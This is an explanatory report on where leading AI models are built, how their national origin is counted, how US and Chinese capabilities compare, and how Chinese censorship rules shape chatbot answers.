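# Where the leading AI models are developed, and how national origin shapes views of their political risks

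## What would it mean for an AI model to serve an authoritarian state?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use them to answer questions, write software and deal with customers. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Some critics argue that Chinese models carry the politics of the Chinese state wherever people use them. Others argue that the American AI industry serves fascist ends.

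The charge against Chinese models has official backing in Washington. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). In November 2026 the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation of American companies that build on Chinese models. The two chairmen wrote that the developers of the models those companies adopt increasingly "answer to Beijing". They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They added that software is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, since a company can download a model, rename it and pass it on with its original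 training intact. The belief is also common outside Congress. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the model-testing firm Vals AI, describes a widespread assumption that regulation and censorship give Chinese models "highly impenetrable pro-CCP positions", but considers it too simple.

Scholars and essayists make the charge against the American industry more than governments do. *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*, by the German philosopher of technology Mühlhoff, presents a bestseller that its publisher says will explain "increasingly fascist tendencies" in an alliance between technology companies and the new right. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, asks whether "technofascism" names a new pattern of capitalist power centred on the largest technology companies. Toscano's examples range from Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok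 models, to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Toscano places on the "putatively more liberal wing". flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact* disputes the view, which it attributes to the writer Jürgen Geuter, that AI is fascist by nature. Mühlhoff has also drawn criticism from the left. Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, an article in the German edition of the socialist magazine Jacobin, objects that Mühlhoff lumps together cyberlibertarianism, the wish to free digital life from the state, and neoreaction, a movement that wants to replace democracy with something closer to rule by a chief executive. Kremers argues that someone who merges the two cannot explain why the technology elite is moving right.

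### How developers make and serve a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most text. The developer collects a very large amount of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and discards what it considers duplicate, poor or unwanted. It then trains the model to predict each token (usually a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to lower the average value of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model becomes likely to produce statements that recur in the text in many forms and unlikely to produce statements the text lacks, without anyone entering facts or opinions into the weights one by one.

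After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer gives it example conversations to imitate, has people or other models score its answers, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Through this training, the developer sets the model's manner and teaches it which requests to refuse.

The result is a file of numbers. The host is whoever runs that file on computers and offers it to users. The host usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message. It may also install filters, separate programs that check questions going in and answers coming out, and may connect the model to a search engine. None of these additions changes the weights. The host also holds the record of every conversation, and it must obey the courts and police of the country where it operates.

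Some developers keep their models' weights private, while others publish them. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose numerical weights and biases are public for download. A downloaded model retains the effects of pretraining and post-training, but it comes without the original company's system prompt, filters and servers, which the new operator can replace or do without. The new operator can also change the model's behavior through further post-training. The download almost never includes the pretraining text, so the operator can't read the material that shaped the model. Two people who both use "a Chinese model" may therefore be using quite different systems if one uses the developer's own app, running on servers in China, and the other runs a modified copy in the United States.

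### What "authoritarian" and "fascist" mean

In everyday argument both words mean roughly "oppressive". Scholars use them for different things, and the difference affects what anyone would have to prove.

In *Taking off the blinkers*, Glasius (2018) distinguishes two academic uses of "authoritarian". In comparative politics it describes a regime that does not hold periodic free and fair elections. In psychology it describes a personality, with values that predict how someone votes. Glasius finds that neither helps much in judging what elected leaders do in office and proposes classifying practices instead. An authoritarian practice is an organised pattern of actions "sabotaging accountability to people over whom a political actor exerts control", by denying them information or a voice. Rigged elections and censorship qualify, as does a sustained campaign of official disinformation in a democracy,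 but a single political lie does not.

A chatbot that hides a massacre from the citizens of the state responsible closely fits Glasius's definition. The definition fits less well when a Brazilian runs the same model at home, because Beijing exerts no control over a Brazilian. *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (Glasius, 2018) allows for authoritarian practices in transnational settings, but "propaganda" seems the better word for much of what a foreign user would see.

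The regime definition still works tolerably well for whole countries. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts China among the autocracies and places it in the lowest group on its index of liberal democracy. It also records a steep fall for the United States. According to the Pew Research Center, V-Dem moved the country from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy", with a score of 0.57 out of 1, its lowest since 1965. The decline was mainly in the checks that the legislature and courts place on the president. Nord and colleagues write that elections remain stable "for now".

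Fascism is a narrower term. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, by Fuchs, quotes an influential 2004 definition by the historian Robert Paxton. He describes fascism as marked by an obsession with the community's decline, humiliation or victimhood, and by "compensatory cults of unity, energy, and purity". A mass party of committed nationalist militants, working uneasily with traditional elites, abandons democratic liberties and uses violence without legal or ethical restraint to cleanse the nation at home and expand it abroad. The scholar Roger Griffin defines fascism by its doctrine, "palingenetic ultranationalism", an extreme nationalism built on a myth of national rebirth. Paxton distrusts such short definitions and looks at what fascists do and who helps them. Fuchs thinks both approaches neglect economics, and treats fascism as the most violent form of a right-wing authoritarianism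 that grows out of crises in capitalism.

So a state can be authoritarian without being fascist. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy that V-Dem places in its lowest group with China, has no mass party of militants. A movement can also be fascist without governing, as the British Union of Fascists was in the 1930s. In *The Five Stages of Fascism*, Paxton (1998) adds a historical condition that bears on both charges, which is that a society must have known political liberty before fascism can arise there. China meets this condition poorly and the United States meets it easily, but meeting it is far from enough to make a country fascist.

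Under Paxton's definition, a company that trains AI models is not a mass party, and at most it could be among the elites who collaborate with one, as German businesses did when they rearmed the country with the Nazis. The charge of fascism against American AI companies therefore depends on how one judges the politicians and movements they work with. In the same article, Paxton complained that "fascist" had become "the most banal of epithets", but he wanted scholars to keep the word and use it carefully.

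### Content, use and ownership

Both charges mix three questions about a model: what its answers contain, what people use it for, and who owns it and profits from it. In a 2025 announcement, the House Select Committee on China raised all three. It accused DeepSeek of suppressing material on democracy and Taiwan, which concerns content, and of sending Americans' data to China, which concerns use. It also objected that a company with links to the Communist Party owns the platform. Any of these accusations could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Anyone can test content by asking the model questions. Evidence of use comes from contracts, leaked documents and the conduct of armies and police forces, and evidence of ownership comes from company filings.

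The three do not always occur together. A model could describe every government's crimes candidly while a secret police force used it to sort informers' reports. Another could repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan but be used only to rebook hotel rooms. Freese (2026), in *AI Does Not Need to Be Fascist to Serve Fascism*, argues that a "politically indifferent" machine can still be extremely useful to people with political aims, because it makes surveillance and the sorting of populations cheaper. The American politics site Talking Points Memo likewise separates the technology from the political alliances forming around it, and asks who controls AI and on what terms.

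Critics of Chinese models write mostly about content and ownership, while critics of the American industry write mostly about use and ownership, which is one reason they so often fail to address each other's arguments. Toscano's main example is Palantir, a defence contractor that sells data-analysis software rather than chatbots, so an American model that answers freely about Tiananmen Square does not refute Toscano's case. Likewise, a list of Palantir's contracts is not evidence about whether DeepSeek censors.

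### How a state can act on a model

Law is the most obvious way for a state to make a model serve it. A government can forbid some answers, demand others, or require a licence before a company opens a service to the public. China's rules for public chatbots, which cover political content, are the best-known example. Licensing tends to constrain developers more than a prohibition alone, because they must satisfy an official before they earn anything and so have reason to be more cautious than the rules require. Complying with the law does not always change the model's weights, since a developer may train the model to comply or leave it unchanged and add a separate filter.

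A state can also influence a model by changing the text available to train it. If censors delete accounts of an event from the country's websites while its newspapers print one approved version thousands of times, a developer who collects text from that country's web will collect the approved version without the deleted accounts. Text that a government has scripted or selected for publication is called state-coordinated media. Officials don't have to give the developer orders or even know that it exists, and the developer may be foreign. An American company that wants its model to write good Chinese has to train it on Chinese text, much of which censors have already shaped.

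Governments can also influence developers by providing money or threatening to withhold it. They buy AI services, invest in developers and supply them with computing power. The House Homeland Security Committee says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers to bear heavy losses. Companies in that position have reason to keep their backers satisfied. Governments also fine companies, exclude them from contracts and cut off their supplies. The Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations it names. Purchasing affects how a model is used more directly than it affects the content it produces, because a ministry that buys a model decides what to use it for.

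Informal pressure leaves the least evidence. An official phones a company, or a minister attacks it in public, and executives adjust before anyone issues an order. Glasius describes this in Hungary, where a 2010 media law created a board controlled by the governing party. The board does not formally censor, but its power to impose prohibitive fines on broadcasters has had a chilling effect on Hungarian media. Democracies have milder versions. The congressional report of November 2026 has no legal force, but it names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as users of Chinese models, which may well discourage other companies from using them.

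A company's owner can change the same parts of a model with no state involved. Owners can choose the training text, instruct the people who run post-training, or have a system prompt rewritten in an afternoon, and they may act from conviction or for profit. One way to distinguish an owner's influence from a state's is to ask whether the change would have happened if the government had no power to reward or hurt the company. Sometimes the answer is unclear, as when a shareholder is state-owned and so is both owner and state. Mühlhoff's publisher describes Musk and President Trump dismissing public employees together "in order to build an AI state". If that description is right, the two kinds of influence are also hard to separate in the United States.

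### One question, followed through the stages

Suppose a user asks an AI model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. On the night of 3 June and the following morning, the Chinese army shot its way into central Beijing to end weeks of pro-democracy protest. Soldiers killed protesters and bystanders, many of them in the streets leading to the square. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to several thousand. The government has never permitted an open count, and its censors keep the subject off the Chinese internet.

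Censorship of the training data could change the answer before the model exists. A model trained on foreign newspapers and survivors' memoirs will give a high probability to words like "troops opened fire" when the killings come up. If censors had emptied the source websites, or if the developer had discarded every document that mentioned the killings, other words would become more likely, perhaps "political turmoil", the Chinese government's phrase. The user would see a vague or evasive account and no sign that anyone had withheld anything. The same model might answer better in English than in Chinese, because its training text differs between the two languages.

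Post-training could instead teach the model to refuse. The developer could include examples in which the assistant declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, or tell its raters to give a lower score to any answer that mentions the deaths. The model's weights may still contain the information, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

After that, the host takes over. One line in the system prompt may be enough to make the model avoid sensitive events in Chinese history, and the host can add or delete that line within minutes. If the model looks things up, its answer will depend on the pages the search engine returns. An input filter can match "4 June" against a list of banned terms and send back a stock reply without passing the question to the model. An output filter checks the model's answer. Since most services display text as the model produces it, a user may see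 an accurate paragraph appear and then be replaced by an apology.

Whoever hosts the model could also leave its answers unchanged and keep a record of who asked. For a user in Beijing, that record might matter more than the answer, and no test of the model's answers would reveal it.

With open weights, an investigator can narrow down the cause. If the developer's app conceals the killings but a downloaded copy describes them, the cause is the host's prompt, search or filters. If both conceal them, the cause is in the weights. A little further training will often undo a learned refusal, but it cannot recover an account that the training text never contained. Locating the cause does not establish the motive. The developer may have acted because a regulator required it, because it wanted a government contract or because its owner agrees with the party. It may also have only collected text that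 already omitted the killings.

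## Where are the leading models developed, and how is that counted?

Many figures on where AI models are developed rely on country assignments made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. It records who developed each model, where the developer is based and, if it can find out, how much computing power the training took. Many readers see these data second-hand in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

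### Notable models in 2025

The survey counts notable models, which Epoch's staff select for advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being highly cited. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Companies working without a university made 87 of the year's 95 notable models.

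| Place | Notable models, 2025 | Developers and their totals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Meta 3, University of Illinois 3, Nvidia 2, Allen Institute for AI 1 |
| China | 30 | Alibaba 11, DeepSeek 4, Tsinghua University 4, ByteDance 3, Moonshot 3, Zhipu 3, MiniMax 2, Ant Group 1, Baidu 1, CUHK Shenzhen Research Institute 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | LG AI Research 4 |
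| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong Polytechnic University 1 |
| Canada, France, United Kingdom | 1 each | None among the 20 developers that the survey lists |

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Anthropic makes Claude. Alibaba makes Qwen, Moonshot makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, makes GLM.

The ten Chinese organisations in the table have 33 models in total, but the national total is 30, most likely because a joint model counts once for each partner. Epoch AI credits GLM-4.6, for instance, to both Zhipu and Tsinghua. The places in the table account for only 89 of the 95 models because the survey's chart shows only selected places.

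The number of models a company releases is a poor guide to whether it leads. OpenAI has nearly three times as many entries as Anthropic, but an Anthropic model ranked first in the survey's own quality comparison in March 2026. The tally does show that a few companies produce a large share of the models, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounting for 42 of the 95 releases.

### How a model gets its country

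Epoch AI's staff select notable models by hand. Under Epoch's published criteria, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is more). It also qualifies if it achieves state-of-the-art results on a recognised test or has comparable historical significance. Staff can admit other models at their discretion, for example because they are unusually good for their price. About 30% of the 3,731 models in the database count as notable.

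Epoch's staff find new models through the news, announcements from the main laboratories, test results and highly cited papers. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, so little-known models from late 2025 may well be missing, and later editions may give different totals for the same year. It is unclear whether this understates China's total. Epoch's team made a particular effort to search Chinese sources for its separate list of large models, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025).

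Charts also differ in how they assign models to countries. Suppose a university in Toronto and a company in Beijing publish a model together. Stanford HAI credits a country if at least one author belongs to an institution based there, so it would count the model once for Canada and once for China. Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models would list it under "Multinational" and count it for neither country. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the writer Dror Poleg, uses the same Epoch AI database but would give each country half of the model's computing power. All three rules are defensible, but only Stanford HAI's can make the national totals add up to more than the number of models.

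Britain's total can depend heavily on how Google DeepMind is counted. DeepMind began as a London company, and Google bought it in 2014. Epoch AI treats Google and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, and lists Google DeepMind's models, including the 2025 versions of Gemini, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind as part of Google when it counts by developer. It also seems to have counted Gemini as American only, since it lists just one British model for 2025. Applying the one-author rule to Epoch's double label would have given Britain about a dozen.

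How a model's origin is counted affects even the claim that the United States makes all the best models. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, on Epoch AI's scale for comparing capabilities. Epoch still counts the frontier as entirely American. The American label is probably the more useful one for someone asking which government could put pressure on Gemini's developer, since the parent company is in California, but it would mislead someone asking where the researchers live.

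### Two measures of the gap between the United States and China

According to Stanford HAI, the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 2.7%. Epoch's analysts, however, say that China has never caught up.

The 2.7% comes from the Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale modelled on chess's Elo ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

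That division has little meaning, because an Elo-type scale has no natural zero. Only differences between scores count. If the Arena took 1,000 points off every model, none of its predictions would change, but the same 39 points would become a gap of 8.4%. The scale is built to answer a different question, which is how often one model should beat another. On the usual Elo formula, a model that leads by *d* points wins with probability

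1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With *d* = 39 this gives 0.556, so voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win for each. GPT-4 led the best open-weight model of May 2023 by 174 points. Stanford HAI reports that lead as 15.2%, and it corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons.

A 56% win rate is a small advantage that a casual user could easily miss. It may also understate the difference on difficult work, because two models that both answer an easy question well will split the votes, even if one is much better on hard questions. A high rank may also partly reflect practice on this kind of test. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that training on data from the site improves results on Arena-style tests, and that companies can distort the ranking by privately testing several variants of a model.

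Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model then available and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. China's lag is the time since that date. It has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that has held the top score on the index since 2023 has come from the United States.

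Those data run to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April. However, the scores are estimates, and some are imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a central score of 145, just under o3's 147, but its uncertainty range runs from 140 to 153, which also includes GPT-5's score. An average lag over three years is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

The two results are compatible. A developer's model can be half a year behind and still give answers that people like nearly as much, because a model from half a year ago was already good at most of what people ask. The lag matters more to someone who needs a model for the hardest tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

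Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which still contradicts Epoch's finding that American models have led without interruption. But the Arena scores that Stanford HAI prints for the release of DeepSeek-R1, the episode it describes in most detail, show the American model slightly ahead.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it with a method called GRPO, in which the model produces a group of answers to the same question, fixed rules score them, and training favours the answers that scored higher than the rest of the group. This saves the computation needed to run a second model as a critic.

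In February 2025 R1 had 1,400 points on the Arena and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, which implies that o1 would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. An article by Epoch AI's staff, listed in its *Open-weight models*, put R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's. R1 came out two years after GPT-4 and, according to the database, used roughly a fifth as much computation in training. Some investors concluded that cheaper training methods would hurt American companies, and major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI.

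R1 appears further behind on other measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that it matched a score a proprietary model had reached 130 days earlier. *Kimi K3* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's AI research newsletter Interconnects, attributes R1's success to speed, as DeepSeek turned to reasoning models early and released one before many American companies did. That sort of lead is real but tends not to last, since the other companies were already working on reasoning models.

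### The gap at the end of 2026

Most recent estimates compare open-weight models with proprietary ones rather than comparing countries directly. They are still a rough guide to how China compares with the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are proprietary. But the match is imperfect, because the best Chinese model on the Arena in March 2026 was proprietary and scored ten points higher than the best open-weight model.

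According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag behind Fable 5.1 was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days although Kimi had not changed. A lag measured this way depends on how recently each side released a model, and it ignores models that laboratories have built but not released.

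The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download, so a company that wants the strongest model it can run on its own machines has reason to choose a Chinese one.

The measured lag between open-weight models and the leading models is shortest on broad indices. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on narrower and less familiar tests. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in the ability to attack and defend computer systems, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. Across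 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten when they are private. This may help explain the pattern, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or otherwise, which would help them less on private ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Zhipu's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Earlier internal tests of open-weight models had shown a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are broadly consistent, since AI models can improve a lot in several months.

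Estimates of how far China trails in AI have changed quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Lambert cut his estimate of the general gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The latest forecasts are that the gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

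### Large models and computing power

Counting only large models changes the picture a little. Epoch AI calls a model large-scale if its training took more than 10²³ operations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Developers in the United States made over half of the known large-scale models, and developers in China made a quarter, a share that has been growing. Developers in the European Union made 45, and those in the United Kingdom made 42. The threshold is no longer very selective, since GPT-4, trained before March 2023, took about 200 times as many operations.

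Countries other than the United States and China have a much smaller share when the measure is total training computation. Those two account for nearly all of the estimated total for Epoch's list of notable models, as Poleg shows with data to August 2026. The estimates cover only some of the models. They are least reliable for the largest ones, which add most to the total, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest systems. Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as "speculative".

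Chips are easier to trace than training runs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The Chinese figure is less certain because of smuggling. By the end of 2025, smugglers may have brought in computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

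China's position therefore looks weaker on measures closer to the hardware. The United States leads by less than two to one in notable models, about two to one in large-scale models and about seven to one in computing power. Chinese developers have built more models relative to their computing power, which reflects well on their engineers but is also a reason to expect trouble if they can't get more chips.

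### What a country label leaves out

Epoch AI assigns an international company's large models to the country where the company is headquartered, and acknowledges that this may understate other countries' contributions. The models may have been trained in a different country.

American export law also classifies companies by headquarters. Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in China have needed an American licence to receive advanced AI chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also applies to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in a note to clients, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). This had been unclear for subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) describes the suspicion that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries there to obtain Nvidia's most advanced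 chips without licences, after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a wider set of Biden-era rules.

But a company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in someone else's data centre and sending the work over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access completely. If they are right, Moonshot's Kimi models, which every index lists as Chinese,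 depend heavily on computers outside China.

AI chips also have national origins. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. American developers depend on TSMC as much as anyone. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. No Western frontier model seems to have been made entirely in one country, chips included, and building one that way in China would be hard.

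Money and people also cross borders. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, and Alibaba's shares trade in both New York and Hong Kong. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, many of them immigrants, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017. Counting models by headquarters would not show this decline until much later, if at all.

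A company can also change its nationality label by moving its headquarters. Manus, which makes AI agents and has Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025, so a headquarters rule would count its later products as Singaporean. The move does not by itself change who writes the software or what the founders' relatives in China might fear. Retrained models raise a similar problem. The database records the country of the organisation that developed a model, so an American company that retrains a downloaded Chinese model would normally get an American entry. Epoch AI records the model a developer started from in a separate field, which is filled in for 709 of the 3,731 models. That field is more useful than the country for checking whether a model may have inherited censorship.

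### Developers elsewhere

Our World in Data lists 20 countries and territories that had some part in developing a large-scale model by August 2026, including less obvious ones such as Finland, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Bulgaria. The list is long because the threshold for "large-scale" is low and because one foreign co-author is enough to add a country.

Few of these places have a developer near the frontier. South Korea ranks third in the count of notable models mainly because of LG, whose research arm helped develop four of the country's five. France has only one notable model, but the French company Mistral performs better than that count suggests. Its best model had 1,416 points in Stanford HAI's Arena figures for March 2026, eight fewer than DeepSeek's best and 81 more than Meta's. It would win about 38% of comparisons against Claude Opus 4.6. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation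 Institute publishes the Falcon models, and Swiss public institutions have built an open model called Apertus. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, but neither appears in the survey's chart of notable models for 2025.

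## How does Chinese state censorship reach the answers of Chinese models?

In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public is legally responsible for what the chatbot writes. It has to test its model before launch and correct it afterwards, and the government can suspend the service if the company fails. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises censorship of the Chinese internet.

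### The Interim Measures

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those that customers reach through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore keep an uncensored model for its own research, and a company that served only foreign customers would apparently be exempt too.

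Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. It bans content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", along with content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, much of which other countries also restrict. The political terms are vague and the article makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of the 1989 killings could easily count as harming the nation's image.

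Before launching a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a provider must put it through a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator (Article 17). The description is broad enough to cover any general-purpose chatbot. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled the data (Article 19). Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and the provider can be prosecuted if it has committed a crime (Article 21).

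Article 9 classes the provider as a producer of online content, so a chatbot company is responsible for its chatbot's replies much as a publisher is responsible for its articles. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off people who use the service for illegal activities, keep the records and report them. A user in China who presses a chatbot on a forbidden subject may therefore face a risk that a foreign researcher asking the same questions does not.

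The rules also apply to foreign services. Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take technical measures against services from abroad that break the rules. China had begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the rules existed. Chinese developers therefore face little competition at home from chatbots that answer political questions freely.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, place these rules in an older system of delegated censorship. Social media companies in China monitor and delete their users' posts, while the CAC monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. A company risks much more punishment for letting banned content through than for blocking content needlessly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, expect developers in that position to make their models refuse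 more than the state would censor, because a broad refusal is cheaper to build than a careful one.

### How a company tests its own model

The thresholds are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which have to meet the thresholds themselves, helped to draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

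| Stage | What the standard requires or recommends |
|---|---|
| Collecting training text | Reject any source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest |
| Training | Treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality |
| Testing answers | Prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk; at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all of them |
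| Testing refusals | Prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer; it must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second |
| Screening | Keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week |
| Running the service | Check what users type, and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material |

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A company can't meet it by putting a filter in front of an uncensored model, so it has to change the model itself, through the choice of training text or post-training.

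A model also can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese politics, because the questions it should answer have to include some on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must still avoid the banned content. An obvious way to meet both requirements is to train the model to give the official account.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. Ben Murphy, who edited the English translation for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts in an accompanying note whether the more stringent measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, treats the thresholds as a real condition of approval. It adds that the companies most likely write the harmless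 test questions themselves. A model could then pass the 5% test and still refuse many reasonable questions that its developer had not included.

### Registration and enforcement

A company that offers a generative AI service files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed registers the app with a local office and must display the model's name and number. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, including 133 added in September and October, and another 955 apps had been registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*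 (2026). The system doesn't stop companies from launching products, but these totals can't show how much successful applicants changed to get accepted.

After launch, the CAC enforces the rules partly through campaigns. A three-month campaign that began in April 2025 had two phases. The first dealt with illegal AI apps and unlabelled AI content, and the second with impersonation, rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025). Jiang (2025) reports in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that officials handled more than 3,500 violations involving AI products and removed over 960,000 items in the first phase. The main targets were deepfakes, cloned voices and missing labels.

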